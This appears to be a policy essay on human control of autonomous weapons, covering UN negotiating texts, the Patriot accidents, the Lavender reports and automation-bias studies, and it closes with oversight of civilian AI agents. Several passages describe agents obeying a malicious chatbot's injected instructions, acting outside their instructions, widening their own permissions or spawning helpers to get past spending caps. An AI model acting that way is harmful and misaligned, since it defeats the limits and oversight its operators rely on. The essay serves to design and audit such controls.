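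Britain told the UN Secretary-General that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, according to the Lieber Institute. It defines them as weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. Since Britain decides what involvement is appropriate, it could keep the statement true by lowering its standard. It adds that the involvement must result in meaningful human control and satisfy its legal obligations. Nothing suggests that Britain is using the definition to hide a weapon, but outsiders have no threshold against which to check its claim.

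Russia would give states even more discretion by letting each choose its own forms and methods of human control. If no minimum applies, Russia could count a general's approval of a campaign plan as human control over every strike that follows. At the meeting where Russia took this position, Austria warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" might undermine the law, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

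Negotiators removed "context-appropriate" from the main phrase in 2026, but "control and human judgement" sets no minimum either. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* says that during consultations that January, a few observers asked for wording to make clear that people must always retain judgement and control. Adding "always" would rule out having no human control, but a state could still comply with a token amount.

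A useful minimum would list what the user must know and be able to do in every context. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* identified the lack of a clear requirement that users adequately understand the system and its potential effects where they plan to use it. States could also require every weapon either to let someone stop it or to disarm itself when it loses contact. The context could then raise these requirements but never lower them. Under these rules, the commander in Case B would have to know about the excavators, and the munition would have to disarm after ten minutes.

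### Software that only recommends targets

Whether Case C falls outside the Geneva definition depends on what "intervention" means in the phrase "without intervention by a human being". It could mean any approval, including the analyst's 20-second one, or only an approval that could realistically change the outcome.

Australia said in the August debate that the text was not meant to capture decision-support systems that provide information to an autonomous weapon. Leaving them out is not inherently evasive, and the ICRC's definition also excludes them. France pointed out that international humanitarian law still applies to systems outside the definition. The analyst's superiors must still do everything feasible to verify each target.

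Measures written specifically for autonomous weapons, such as those against automation bias, do not cover decision-support software. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn et al. (2025) point out that such software may not qualify as an autonomous weapon because people remain in charge, even though its use may significantly increase civilian deaths. They warn that a focus on lethal autonomous weapons can cause people to overlook these systems.

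The exclusion has also become harder to apply. Australia was discussing the older phrase "functionally integrated", but the newer phrase, "operate together", could easily describe software that finds targets and armed drones that strike them. If so, the analyst's approval may be all that keeps the combination outside the definition, so it matters what counts as approval.

Even if the dropped clause on "only nominal human input" were restored, states would decide what "nominal" means. A more precise version would count approval as intervention only if the person has information from outside the software, enough time to examine it, and the authority to reject the target without penalty. The time condition is especially important given the evidence on rushed approvals.

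Australia's statement documents the exclusion, but there is no public record of a state citing the Geneva definition to defend rapid approvals. That defence would have little legal value, because the text is non-binding and a state can violate the duty to verify targets whatever kind of software it uses.

### Putting an interpretation on record

Turkey joined the consensus on the basis of a long statement, which it asked the chair to enter in the record and publish on the convention's website. In Turkey's reading, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

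Few governments would dispute the point about constant control, which the ICRC does not demand either. The claim about new standards matters more. The control measures could be read as describing what states need to do in practice to comply with existing law, and a state that ignored them would then have to explain how else it complies. Turkey reads them as adding nothing to the obligations each state already accepts. It also denied that the provisions using "must" necessarily reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

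Turkey's statement also shows how a state could satisfy a specific measure on paper. Paragraph 36(d) covers material changes to the mission, and Turkey understands it to permit autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. That reading is sensible for a drone that has to fly around a storm. But the commander in Case B could also authorise the munition in advance to double its search area if it found nothing in the first hour. On Turkey's reading, the munition could then search 200 square kilometres without breaking the rule.

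Turkey has a legitimate reason for caution, because it does not want to accept the rules of Additional Protocol I indirectly. It stated its position openly before the text was adopted. The text is not binding, and other states do not have to share Turkey's interpretation. But if the elements become the basis of a treaty, Turkey can cite its statement as evidence of what it agreed to.

Statements can also make a text stricter. If states accept the chair's reading of "specific group of targets", they cannot treat a whole class of vehicles as a group that people have chosen.

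States could draft a treaty that applies the control measures in addition to existing obligations and prohibits reservations to those measures. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a statement that a state makes on joining a treaty is a reservation if it aims to exclude or modify the legal effect of a provision, whatever the state calls it. Turkey could decline to join, but if it joined, it could not avoid the measures by calling its position an interpretation.

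### The defence of deliberate ambiguity

Negotiators often leave words open because more precise text would have no chance of being adopted. The chair told delegations in August that every added word was "a possible bone of contention", and asked only whether they could live with the result. Ireland, which wanted a broad definition, thought it was futile to look for a watertight one before treaty negotiations had begun. In the 3 September debate, recorded in another United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain defended using careful diplomatic language and leaving lawyers and engineers to work out the principles elsewhere. Portugal thought delegations could be flexible because they were not negotiating a treaty.

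Ukraine also argued that international humanitarian law deliberately leaves even basic notions such as violence and collateral damage undefined, and that people interpret them case by case using common sense. The comparison helps only up to a point because, as critics of the term "meaningful" observe, an open term becomes clearer only when someone applies it in public.

Open wording can also accommodate technical change. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, the United States warned against "hasty judgments" about emerging technology because people often change their views as they gain experience. It also wanted states to describe autonomous weapons so they could understand each other, without using the description to advance a ban. Cameroon, which wants strong human control, also welcomed the provision that lets states revise the definition later.

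Technical change is a much stronger reason to keep definitions of machines open than to leave people's duties open. The phrase "is capable of" covers weapons that nobody has invented yet, but still makes clear whether a definition includes a munition that can choose its own targets. An open term for human control does not make clear what the commander who launches that munition must do. States could keep the definition of the weapon flexible while specifying what its user must know, decide and be able to stop.

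Ambiguity helped states reach agreement in September and preserved provisions that a later treaty could strengthen. It achieved less in November, when Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the Review Conference's final report, as Løvold reports. The talks can continue, but governments that want a treaty and those that oppose one have postponed their disagreement for up to two years.

In the August debate, Switzerland offered a more practical test by asking what the narrower definition was supposed to exclude. Negotiators could ask the same about each open phrase in the control measures, using actual weapons and missions. They can safely leave some of the wording loose if they agree that a munition like the one in Case B must disarm when it loses contact. Otherwise, they will have hidden their disagreement under a shared phrase and left the commander to resolve it alone.

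## Whether people can exercise the judgement the standards assume

Even a precisely worded treaty would fail if people could not do what it required. Every standard of control assumes that a person with enough time, information and authority will notice when a weapon or its software is wrong. Evidence on whether people do notice comes mainly from accidents, disputed wartime testimony and a few experiments.

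### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's operator is "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode, where a person must authorise each launch, and "on the loop" in automatic mode, where the system fires unless the person intervenes.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and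 to trust the Patriot system". If the crew that fired had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Trust was only part of one of the eight contributory factors that the British inquiry identified. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. Even a more sceptical crew would have had little information to contradict the computer with.

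After this accident, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders wanted a second look before any launch. John Hawley is a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the accidents. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone chose to make a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries would then fire automatically. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F-18.

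The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that operators had learned to trust the software. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the system faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error could cause an accident. The board called for more operator involvement and control. According to Armed Forces Journal, an Army laboratory team had recommended the same, along with more expert crews.

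Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system even then, because they struggle to stay alert when nothing happens and need time to understand the situation when something does. An Army general described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army also reduced crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

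Patriot already operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody clearly defined. In practice, it could mean little more than having someone at the console. Two accidents cannot show how often misplaced trust leads to errors, and Hawley is not a neutral observer, because he had warned in 1992 against relying on automatic mode. But the British inquiry and the American panel both support his account of the training.

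### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of rushed approvals concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six intelligence officers described it to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published his report in +972 and Local Call in April 2024. One source, quoted by Longreads (2024), said they normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. An officer quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre handled dozens of targets a day and said they had "zero added-value as a human".

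What the analyst checks matters as much as the 20 seconds spent checking. Confirming that a target is male catches an error only if the software has marked a woman. A man the software has wrongly linked to an armed group will pass, however long the analyst takes.

The reported 10 per cent error rate comes from the same testimony. According to Ynetnews, sources said that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90 per cent of them accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, one in ten people on it would be there by mistake. The 10 per cent figure is not the error rate for strikes, because analysts may have rejected some of the names and other mistakes can occur after approval.

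Israel's military, the IDF, denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It says the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people confirmed as lawful targets. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. In both, software can gather and sort the intelligence, and the main question is how carefully people examine the results before a strike. Analysts under pressure may not have carried out the independent examination a directive required, and other people may have examined a target that one analyst reviewed for only 20 seconds.

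Because the officers are anonymous, outsiders cannot check what each one did or whether their experience was typical. Abraham told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (*+972 and Local Call*) that some sources are whistleblowers, while others speak openly because they think everything done in the war is justified. This makes it less likely that all of them wanted to discredit the army, but it does not make their figures representative. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the military's systems.

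Later reporting has not settled the matter. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, found that senior officers had fiercely debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite it in concluding that the account of decisions made in seconds was probably incorrect. They think use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The Lieber Institute article treats the 20 seconds as established fact, which the evidence does not justify. But if commanders did set a confidence level and analysts accepted whatever met it, their approval would have added little, however long it took.

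### How much time careful review needs

An invented example shows why an army might prefer quick approvals. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each and rejects a fifth of the wrong ones finishes in 33 minutes but approves the other 8. A reviewer who spends 10 minutes on each and rejects four-fifths of the wrong ones approves only 2 of them but takes nearly 17 hours.

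The reviewer could save time by concentrating on the 20 recommendations that the software marks as least certain. How well this works depends on whether those are the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

| Invented review of 100 recommendations | Time | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| 20 seconds each | 33 minutes | 8 |
| 10 minutes each | 16 hours 40 minutes | 2 |
| 10 minutes for the 20 least certain, 20 seconds for the rest; 6 mistakes are among the 20 | 3 hours 47 minutes | 4.4 |
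| The same, but only 2 mistakes are among the 20 | 3 hours 47 minutes | 6.8 |

In Case C, an analyst approves 180 targets an hour. Spending 10 minutes on each target would require 30 analysts to keep the same pace. An army therefore cannot keep a promise of careful review unless it adds staff or reduces the number of targets.

The accounts of Lavender give an error rate for the software but none for the people checking it. To assess the analysts' review, investigators would need to know how many wrong recommendations and how many correct ones they rejected.

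### What the experiments measured

Experiments provide firmer numbers, although their tasks are much simpler than targeting in war. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

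Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by arguing that people who know a little about AI tend to overestimate it. But a changed answer may be a correction, so these percentages do not measure how often people accepted bad advice.

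In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To measure automation bias, they looked only at rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI, they estimate that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. They describe this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

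Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they may have been more careful or more interested in the task to begin with. The public also took the test three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used AI tools.

Both experiments may also underestimate how much people rely on targeting software. Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so they had their own judgement to defend, whereas the analyst in Case C sees the software's recommendation first. The researchers also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine has not raised an alert.

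### What improves review

Training probably helps, but nobody has isolated its effect in these cases. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications and added similar incidents to their exercises. Hawley reports that the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley thinks crews need difficult cases and years of practice, because drills teach them to follow a procedure without thinking.

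Proposed standards often call for a slower pace, but the evidence that it helps is limited. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but a delay helps only if new information arrives or someone uses the time to look for it. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the effect of time alone is unclear. The time limits also differed by only three seconds, so the experiment is weak evidence about the choice between 20 seconds and 10 minutes.

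The evidence for giving people independent information is stronger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people question the software's output and check it independently. Explanations from the software can backfire if they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially for people who know little about AI. The British inquiry similarly thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado.

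Adding a second reviewer helps much less if both people look at the same screen. If each independently catches a fifth of the 10 wrong recommendations in the invented example, 6.4 remain on average, but if both miss the same ones, 8 remain, as many as with one reviewer.

Showing uncertainty might help people decide what to check, but these experiments offer only indirect evidence because participants never saw a probability for the individual recommendation, as they might on a targeting display. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the comparable members of the public responded almost equally to tested and untested advisers.

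Improving the software can make human review worse. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the software makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases and the reviewer catches 2, leaving 8. If better software makes only 5 mistakes but the reviewer now catches only a tenth of them, 4.5 would remain. Fewer mistakes would get through, even though the reviewer would catch a smaller share of them.

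### Comparing people, software and the two together

People also make mistakes without software, or by ignoring it. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In their experiment, the public got only 52 per cent of the unhurried practice rounds right, when guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50 per cent. Someone who performs that badly should usually accept advice from a well-tested system.

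Closer supervision can also lead to deaths. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted at least eight successes. Hawley thinks operators who distrust the automation and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed by a large missile attack.

A fair test would compare the error rates of people alone, software alone and the two together on the same targets. Suppose unaided analysts make 15 mistakes per 100 targets, the software makes 10, and the software with a hasty reviewer makes 8. The combination is then the most accurate, even though the reviewer misses most of the software's mistakes.

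Targeting software that reduces the error rate may still do more harm if it finds targets faster. If unaided analysts produce 10 targets a day, they make 1.5 mistakes. If the analysts and software together produce 100, they make 8. An army could truthfully report that the software had made its targeting more accurate, even though it was attacking more than five times as many wrong targets each day.

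The researchers in both aircraft experiments decided how often the advice was right, so neither experiment can show which arrangement is best. Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, with a rejection rate of about 45 per cent in both groups. That figure appears to include everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, including people whose answer was already right, so it probably overstates distrust of AI.

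### When approval counts as judgement

Approval counts as judgement only if reviewers have a realistic chance of discovering that a recommendation is wrong. One of the conditions proposed earlier for counting approval as intervention was information from outside the software, but this helps only if it can reveal the mistakes the software tends to make. In Case C, the analyst would need information about why the person or object is a lawful target, not just confirmation that the software has matched the right record.

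No experiment described here supports a universal minimum number of seconds. A standard could instead require armed forces to run the planted-target test described earlier in realistic exercises at the pace of real operations. It would also have to set a minimum catch rate and limit how many wrong recommendations remain after review, since reviewers with a high catch rate would still miss many errors if the software made a lot of them. If reviewers failed, the armed forces would have to slow the queue, add staff or stop using the software until they passed. The exercises should also measure how many correct recommendations reviewers reject, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything.

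Reviewers must also understand what will happen if they approve, as the loss of the F-18 shows. A missing answer must never count as consent. An officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to supply more targets in Gaza. Under such pressure, a formal right to refuse without penalty may have little effect unless commanders accept that careful review will produce fewer targets.

The sailor in Case A cannot meet these conditions for each incoming missile, so the important judgements have to come before anyone switches the gun to automatic. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes recording these judgements in an "advance control directive", modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. Commanders would first work through slowed-down simulations of fast engagements, then authorise particular actions in advance. Devitt has not tested the proposal.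 It suits a gun with a narrow task better than the munition in Case B, whose surroundings may change after launch in ways its commander never simulated.

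## Elements that could carry over to civilian AI agents

People who supervise civilian AI agents have much the same problem as the analyst in Case C. An AI agent pursues a goal with little step-by-step instruction, and it can take actions, such as running code or placing orders, faster than anyone can check them. Some of the controls proposed for weapons could help. For now, companies can mostly choose whether to adopt them, because the European Union's oversight rules do not apply yet and the guidance from Singapore and the United States is voluntary.

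### What civilian rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a civilian standard of human control. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for uses listed in an annex, such as remote biometric identification. In the version of 27 July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

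- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

As an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum work from this check if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match could be especially serious in those areas.

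Like the United States directive on autonomous weapons, Article 14 puts the main duty on whoever builds the system, and a provider can comply even if the overseers later do their job badly. It also requires only that overseers be aware of automation bias, and they can be aware of it and still approve everything.

Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the annex and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management,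 had come out by then. An agent that orders office supplies would probably not count as high-risk.

Singapore launched guidance specifically for AI agents in January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced, and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's infocomm and media regulator, says continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an agent makes a payment or permanently deletes data.

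IMDA also suggests auditing the people who approve an agent's actions. If they rarely reject an action or respond very quickly, they may be approving without checking. However, a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent proposes few bad actions, so an auditor would need a version of the planted-target test as well.

The guidance is still changing. In October the government was reviewing its frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that a month later the government was still working on safeguards and standards with industry and foreign partners.

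The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026. It asked for comments on agent security and on how to give agents identities and permissions, according to The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In late October, NIST was still publishing a series of posts on the subject, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that such work is not binding but often influences what supervisors and government buyers expect.

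In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

### A test for borrowing from weapons rules

A rule that works for a munition may be useless for a program that buys printer paper. The following argument, which is an inference and not an official test, gives a way to decide:

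1. If a control element makes a weapon safer, it does so because certain conditions hold.
2. The element will make a civilian agent safer only if those conditions also hold there, or if something else does the same job.
3. For a given element and agent, an auditor can establish that they do.
4. The element is therefore a good candidate for that agent.

A limit on a munition's search area reduces the risk to civilians because the munition stays inside the area and a smaller area contains fewer civilian vehicles. An AI purchasing agent has no search area, but a list of approved suppliers can restrict it in a similar way if the payment system rejects orders to anyone else.

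One objection to premise 1 is that there is little proof that these controls make weapons safer. The Patriot crews were supposed to have positive control of their system, and it still shot down two friendly aircraft. This is a good reason to distrust controls that depend on someone staying alert. The objection is weaker against limits on area or number of strikes, because they reduce the possible harm even if nobody is watching.

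Businesses capped payments, named signatories and kept ledgers long before anyone discussed autonomous weapons, so their experience may be a better guide to controlling civilian AI agents than weapons standards are. Regulators should use that experience where it exists. The comparison with weapons helps more with questions that employers rarely had to ask about their staff, such as what a machine should do when it loses contact with its supervisor.

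Premise 2 also states only a necessary condition. An agent can fail in ways a munition cannot, for instance by obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page, so an element that passes the test still needs to be tried on the agent itself.

The objection to premise 3 is that conditions that hold on the day of the audit may not hold a month later. Agents gain tools, their suppliers update the underlying models, and several agents working together can behave in ways that nobody saw when testing each one alone. Auditors can partly address this by repeating their checks and relying on controls that work from outside the agent.

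### Seven elements that pass

The pairings in the table are also inferences. IMDA uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but it compares AI agents with human employees, whose identities, permissions and standard procedures organisations already manage. The American agencies base their practices on existing cybersecurity guidance.

| Element | Weapons clause | Civilian equivalent |
|---|---|---|
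| Advance limits | 2025 UN draft: limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | IMDA: only the tools and data the task needs, with permissions that expire |
| No widening of its own permissions | 2026 UN text: no material change to the mission without a person | IMDA: explicit escalation for higher permissions, which cannot exceed the user's own |
| Timely shutdown | 2025 UN draft: timely deactivation or a self-deactivation mechanism | Article 14: a halt in a safe state |
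| Fresh review after material changes | US directive: new review of a substantially different version | IMDA: full review of model updates or changes in autonomy |
| Realistic testing | US directive: realistic conditions and adaptive opponents | IMDA: tests that mirror live conditions as closely as possible |
| Named accountable person | Schiff's bill: a designated commander | IMDA: an identity for each agent, tied to a supervising agent, a user or a department |
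| Records for later review | Schiff's bill: operators' actions, and the data and logic behind target selection | IMDA: complete logs that preserve failures |

**Advance limits** carry over if something outside the agent enforces them. IMDA recommends access controls that make a forbidden tool impossible to call, rather than an instruction not to call it. An auditor should read the settings and then try to break the limits in a test account, for example by trying to make the agent open a file outside its task. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions fails the audit, even if the agent has obeyed it so far.

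**The ban on widening permissions** can't be checked without a clear record of what a person approved. An auditor can compare the agent's current permissions with the last approved set and treat any unexplained addition as a failure. The auditor should also check whether the agent can create a second agent with wider access, because IMDA warns that current identity systems don't work well for agents that delegate to other agents.

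Old approvals can also accumulate. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session by default, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy can prompt the user again if a later command looks suspicious, but a permanent approval still resembles Turkey's reading of the UN text, under which a commander could authorise changes to a munition's mission in advance. A stricter rule would require each approval to specify the new permission and expire when the task ends.

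**Fresh review** depends on the organisation that uses the agent (the deployer) knowing that something has changed. Armed forces usually control which version of a weapon their troops use, but a company may rent its agent from a supplier that can update it without telling anyone. A contract can substitute for this control by requiring advance notice of updates or letting the company stay on a fixed version. An auditor can then list every change of model, tool or task and check that someone reviewed each material change before it went live.

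IMDA treats refinements to an agent's instructions as minor changes that may get a lighter review. That is reasonable for a spelling correction, but deleting the sentence "ask before ordering" could matter more than switching to a new model. Companies should classify changes by what the agent is now allowed to do, not by the amount of text edited.

**Realistic testing** may work better for civilian agents than for weapons, because repeating a software test thousands of times costs little and hurts nobody. Singapore released a testing kit on 14 October 2026 after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. The kit checks which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what it decided (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* reports that Singapore also introduced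 an accreditation programme for outside testing firms.

An example in IMDA's framework shows why tests should include hostile conditions. Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that questions other companies' chatbots to check whether they are safe. When a malicious chatbot told the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, the agent sometimes did so.

An auditor should also ask how many tests the agent passed. An agent that fails each independent run with probability p passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 3 per cent failure rate would therefore pass 100 runs in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect score on 100 tests cannot comfortably rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent. At that rate, an agent performing 1,000 tasks a day would fail about 30 of them.

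**A named accountable person** carries over only if that person can do something about the agent. IMDA lets organisations tie an agent's identity to another agent or a whole department, which is too loose for this purpose. An auditor could choose an agent at random, ask who answers for it, and then ask that person what its limits are and how to stop it. Someone who does not know, or lacks the authority to stop it, is accountable only on paper. The question of who answers for what is still open in the United States, where NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term these agencies use for AI.)

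**Records** are easier to keep for software than for a munition that destroys itself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the AI Act has separate record-keeping requirements for high-risk systems. An auditor can choose a completed action, reconstruct it from the log alone and compare the result with evidence the agent could not have altered, such as a bank statement.

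The log should record the information the agent received, the permissions it had and every action it attempted, including blocked ones. The agent's own written explanation is not enough because, as IMDA cautions, an AI model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

### A purchasing agent with a 5,000-euro ceiling

Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies from a list of approved suppliers. The agent may place at most 10 orders of at most 500 euros each, and its authority expires after 24 hours. Then:

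maximum direct spending = number of orders × maximum value = 10 × 500 = 5,000 euros

This ceiling is more reliable than the estimates for the munition in Case B, which depended on guesses about traffic and error rates. It holds even if every order is a mistake or a criminal takes over the agent, as long as all payments go through a gateway that the agent cannot change or bypass.

The gateway must count correctly, though. If the agent has placed nine orders and sends two more at the same moment, a badly designed gateway might check both against the old total and accept them, bringing spending to as much as 5,500 euros. If the agent creates three helpers and each receives its own allowance, the four together could spend 20,000 euros. And if the authority renews automatically, the agent could place ten orders just before the renewal and ten just after, spending 10,000 euros within minutes.

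An auditor could test the gateway with a set of attempted orders:

| Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| 490 euros plus 15 euros for delivery | Blocked, because the total is 505 euros |
| 100 euros from an unlisted supplier | Blocked |
| Two orders at once after nine earlier ones | One accepted, one blocked |
| An order by a helper agent | Counted towards the same ten |
| A subscription at 50 euros a month for two years | Blocked, because it commits the company to 1,200 euros |
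| Any order after 24 hours | Blocked until a person issues new authority |

The named person in this example could be the office manager, who chooses the suppliers and authorizes the agent each day. The manager would have to approve any new supplier or increase in the 500-euro limit, and the agent could only request such changes. The company would repeat the tests before switching to a new model, and its log would include the blocked attempts as well as the ten orders.

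One of IMDA's case studies describes a similar arrangement at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that fixes which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a buffer. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits, and blocks and logs anything outside them.

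Terminal 3's method also includes a way to set a limit's numerical value, which the ICRC does not specify. If the office normally spends 2,000 euros a day, the company could add a 25 per cent buffer and cap the daily total at 2,500 euros.

The ceiling limits only direct spending. The agent could stay under it and still order ten useless things, reveal confidential plans to a supplier, or stop production for a day by buying the wrong part for a machine. The company would need separate limits on the data the agent can see and the products it can order.

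### Shutdown times as a measurable duty

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A regulator could make a figure like this a requirement, because it specifies when timing starts, what must stop and how long that may take. The UN draft's "timely" and Article 14's "halt in a safe state" set no time limit.

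A figure of 35 seconds would be useless for the ship's gun in Case A, where the sailor may have only ten seconds. Whether it is good enough for a civilian agent depends on how fast the agent acts and how quickly someone notices a problem:

time the agent keeps acting = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

Suppose the purchasing agent places an order every five seconds. A supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice that the first order is wrong and issue a halt command, and the halt takes another 35 seconds, so the agent stops 55 seconds after the first order. It placed the tenth order at 45 seconds and may have spent the full 5,000 euros. If the gateway enforces a ten-minute gap between orders, the same halt stops the agent after one order, so it can spend at most 500 euros.

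For an agent that acts in the outside world, the clock for a halt should also run until its last external action is complete, because a payment it has requested may still be on its way to the bank after the model stops producing output. The agent should also leave nothing half-finished. An auditor could check this with unannounced drills at busy times, recording the slowest halt instead of the average and looking for incomplete transactions afterwards.

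A shutdown duty also has to cover cases in which nobody can give the shutdown command. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the approval system fails, for instance because the human supervisors are unreachable. This resembles making the munition in Case B disarm when it loses its link. The auditor can test this by disconnecting the supervisor during a drill and checking whether the agent places another order.

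A regulator could require that an agent do no more than a small, fixed amount of damage before it stops, rather than impose the same halt time on every agent. A company whose system takes longer to halt an agent could then comply by spacing out the agent's actions.

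## Elements that would fail for civilian AI agents

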